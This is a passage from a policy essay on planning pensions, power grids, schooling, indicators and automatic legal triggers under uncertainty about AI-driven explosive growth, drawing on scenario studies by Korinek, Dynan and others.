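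Neither path ends near the mean of 4.6, even though that figure corresponds to growth of about 2.1 percent a year, which looks like an ordinary forecast. A power grid built for an economy of the mean size would be about 50 percent too big after steady growth, but would have only about an eighth of the capacity needed after a boom.

The mean also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows:

| Chance of a boom | Median output in 2100 (2026 = 1) | Mean if the boom lasts 10 years | Mean if it lasts 20 years |
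|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 5% | 3 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 10% | 3 | 6.3 | 45 |

Which figure to use depends on the decision. The mean suits an investor who owns a small share of all future output and doesn't mind risk. It is too high as a measure of living standards, because extra income matters less to people who are already rich. If every doubling of income is worth the same, a future with the 5 percent chance of a ten-year boom is only as good as one with a guaranteed output of 3.4.

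The right size for a power grid depends on how the cost of a shortage compares with the cost of unused capacity, not on either average. With a 5 percent chance of a boom, it makes sense to build for the boom only if each missing unit of capacity would cost more than 19 times as much as each unused one. Otherwise the government should build for steady growth, and it should not build for 4.6 in either case.

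### Four ways to plan

Planning around a single baseline growth rate works well for decisions a government can revise every year, such as tax rates, but badly for choices that are hard to reverse or rules that keep applying after the economy has changed. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) warn that a policy fitted closely to a best guess may fail when something unexpected happens.

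A probability-weighted mix counts each path in proportion to its likelihood. The planner needs a probability for every path, an estimate of what would happen on it and a way to value the results. The probabilities are the weak point. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 between 16.5 and 60 percent. Dynan and colleagues consider it "exceedingly difficult" to assign probabilities to their own AI scenarios.

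*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) proposes planning for each growth path separately. In Korinek's business-as-usual scenario, workers who lose their jobs to AI move to more productive ones. In his other two scenarios, AI can do all human work within 20 years or within five, so growth speeds up and wages eventually collapse. He wants governments to test their tax, welfare and financial rules against each scenario and reform any that would fail. He made a similar case to the US Senate in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*.

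In 2023, Korinek gave each of his scenarios a chance of more than 10 percent, and he wants teams of experts to update such estimates regularly. But in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for the American economy. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers.

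| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Even the extreme scenario reaches only about half the threshold for explosive growth. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and important feedbacks between research and automation.

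Separate scenarios show what could go wrong, but they aren't enough to decide how much to spend on preventing it. If protection against the extreme scenario cost 1 percent of GDP a year, a government would need some idea of how likely that scenario was to judge whether to buy it. A small set can also miss the path the economy takes, so Lempert and colleagues recommend having computers generate hundreds to millions of scenarios.

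Under deep uncertainty, experts don't know or can't agree on which model to use, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. All three problems apply to explosive growth. One planning method designed for these conditions is to look for a robust policy, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives on a wide range of paths, instead of the best policy for one forecast. Such policies usually adapt as new information arrives. In the main example used by the method's developers, sustainable development in this century, no fixed strategy was robust. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also wants experts, officials and the public to work out these policies together.

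Dynan and colleagues lean towards robust policies for AI. Waiting would let governments target problems they could see, but they might act too late. Much of the American debate about Chinese import competition came after the damage to workers and towns had become entrenched. If AI shifted income to the owners of capital, those owners might also become powerful enough to block later reforms.

The alternative is to start small now, for example with help for displaced workers or modest government purchases of shares, and expand these programmes if necessary. Governments could also pass laws that take effect automatically when unemployment or capital's share of income crosses a threshold. Dynan and colleagues suggest that such insurance might not cost much, but they give no estimate. Their fastest scenario adds only one percentage point to TFP growth, so they haven't tested whether these policies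 would be adequate under explosive growth.

Some insurance would be expensive. Korinek suggests starting a small basic income that governments could scale up later. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. At that rate, even $1,000 a year would cost over $330 billion. Setting up a payment system and leaving it unused would be much cheaper.

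Robust planning still requires probabilities, but they can be much rougher. Suppose reserving land for future power lines costs $1 billion and would save $50 billion in a boom. Ignoring discounting, the reservation is worthwhile if the chance of a boom is above 2 percent. People who put that chance at 5 percent and at 30 percent can agree to reserve the land, although someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would object.

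### Pensions, power lines and schools

Planning pensions around mean output would be dangerous. In the example above, there is a 95 percent chance that growth stays steady, and a pension promise costing 8 percent of mean output in 2100 would then cost more than 12 percent of actual output. Using a baseline avoids this mistake but doesn't show how far pensions linked to prices or wages could fall behind in a boom.

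A more robust pension rule could keep today's link to prices or wages and add a link to GDP per person when growth exceeds, say, 5 percent a year. It would cost nothing extra under steady growth and give pensioners a share of any boom. The rule would have to ignore rebounds from recessions to avoid false triggers.

The retirement age is harder to plan for, because the right policy could be to raise it or to lower it. The United States has raised the age for full Social Security benefits from 65 to 67 over several decades, and a further increase would save money if people could keep working. But in the scenario with permanent job losses, Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might lower the age to free up jobs. A law that raised the age gradually, but paused if employment among older workers fell sharply, would do better across both cases than a fixed timetable. Long spells without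 work would also reduce people's future Social Security benefits unless Congress changed the formula.

A government can mostly build power lines on the assumption of steady growth, because after a decade of explosive growth most of the capital stock would be new. Routes, planning permission and space for larger substations are exceptions, because money can't secure them quickly. Obtaining them early is fairly cheap and could prevent a bottleneck later.

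A boom could change the kind of transport demand as well as the amount. If machines did most office work, a new commuter railway might run half empty while freight lines were overcrowded. That favours building in stages and choosing routes that can carry both passengers and goods.

For an individual, schooling has the longest planning horizon, because a child who starts school in 2026 may work into the 2080s. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, warns that advances towards AGI could reduce the value of education. An early version of this appears in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. By 2030, wages in office, professional and other cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher, so the relative pay of cognitive work falls by about a third.

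Steering most children into manual trades for that reason would be a mistake, since better robots could take over those jobs next. Cutting back on general education would be even riskier. If the boom never came, those children would have missed schooling they couldn't easily make up, whereas if it did come, a society that had kept its schools open would hardly notice the expense. A broad education with later specialisation therefore looks sensible on nearly every path, and it has value beyond wages.

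Adults will probably need to retrain more than once. Dynan and colleagues report that training works best when it is short and closely tied to what employers need. In one study they cite, retraining raised displaced workers' earnings, but the annual gain faded within a decade, possibly because technology kept changing the demand for skills. About 72 percent of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues support retraining for AI, compared with 37 percent for a universal basic income and 14 percent for a job guarantee.

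### Which signs would come first

Korinek recommends tracking AI's performance, investment in AI, its adoption by businesses, and its effects on productivity and jobs. The timings below are rough inferences.

| Indicator | When it would move | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's performance on real work | Possibly years before growth rises | Businesses might be slow to use capable AI |
| Investment in chips and data centres | Months or years before | Investors might be wrong |
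| Use of AI by businesses | Before or alongside productivity | Surveys may count occasional use as adoption |
| Labour's share of income | Around the start of a boom | It also changes for other reasons |
| Unemployment | Around the start of a boom, if at all | It rises in recessions, and falling wages can keep it low |
| GDP and productivity | Last | Recoveries look like booms, and statisticians revise the data |

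The earliest indicators, such as AI test results, are also the least conclusive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a group of economic sceptics who may accept that AGI is coming but don't expect it to transform the economy before the 2040s. Only widespread adoption and faster productivity growth would show that they were wrong.

By the time governments can tell which scenario is under way, they might have little time left to respond. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the scenarios differ little through 2027, but growth in the extreme one exceeds 15 percent a year by 2030. If growth reached 30 percent a year and a legislature spent two years debating its response, the economy would expand by 69 percent in that time. This is the best argument for passing laws with automatic triggers in advance.

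The choice of trigger matters. A law that took effect when annual unemployment passed 8 percent would work in the extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. But it would also have taken effect after the 2008 financial crisis, when AI had nothing to do with the job losses. More seriously, it could fail to take effect when AI does cause an upheaval. Korinek and colleagues find that if wages could fall freely, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1 percent, while cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. Their figures imply that labour's share of income would still fall to about 45 percent, so a trigger based on that share would work whether or not wages could fall freely.

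AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends this sort of test. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests trying to describe a plausible future in which a proposal makes things better, and expects this to be difficult for many AGI policies.

### What GDP would hide

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone before 2100, which reduces the chance of steady growth from 95 to 94 percent. Median output in 2100 stays at 3 times today's level and the mean falls by less than 1 percent, so these two figures barely reflect the risk of extinction.

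GDP might not show that a catastrophe is coming either, since the economy could boom right up to it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes human extinction among its five possible paths for world GDP per person to 2050. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of computer scientists saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The article attributes much of the danger to the pursuit of economic growth and proposes limits on resource use and more public control of AI. Competition for profit could weaken safety efforts, but the article's claim that a growth-oriented economy would train AI to pursue endless growth is speculative.

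No pension rule or power line can produce an acceptable outcome on a path that ends in extinction. The only policies that help are those that make such a path less likely, and some of them might slow growth. A government therefore needs to assess the risk of catastrophe separately instead of averaging it into a growth forecast.

Output can also grow sharply without making most people better off. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Capital income is 81 percent higher, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, because fewer of them have jobs and the remaining jobs pay less.

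The gains would be large enough to compensate cognitive workers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of GDP would restore these workers' income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. But they know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology. In a less favourable variant, where AI replaces many workers without making production much cheaper and the economy can't easily add capital, compensation would use up 84 percent of the gains.

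Money might not replace everything people lost, either. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67 percent thought a future without traditional jobs for most people would be mostly bad. Planners would learn more from median household income, employment and the distribution of wealth than from GDP alone. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, for example, expect the richest tenth of American households to own 80 percent of all wealth by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

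### The case against planning for explosive growth

Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose the 5 percent chance of a boom is spread evenly over the years to 2100, and an indicator always detects a boom but also goes off by mistake one year in 50. It would give about 30 false alarms for every real one. Governments that reacted strongly each time would waste money, and people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

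Requiring two indicators to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each gave a false alarm one year in 50 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong together only one year in 2,500, and a joint alarm would more likely be real than false. In practice the errors would overlap, since an investment bubble could also push businesses to adopt AI too early. The first response to an alarm should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, such as preparing a tax law or opening more training places.

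Planning for a boom also takes staff and political attention away from more certain problems, such as ageing. This is a good reason not to build a separate plan for every imaginable future, but a weaker objection to policies that are useful anyway. Dynan and colleagues point out that workers will keep losing jobs to new technology and foreign competition, so better help for them could be worthwhile even if AI turned out to matter little. Much of the preparation for a boom would also help with a milder one.

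Fiscal complacency may be the greatest danger, and even some forms of insurance could encourage it. For example, if a government borrowed to buy shares and counted the expected returns without allowing for risk, its budget would look healthier than it was. To guard against this, it could use boom scenarios to design pension rules, triggers and taxes, but wait until the extra revenue arrived before counting it.
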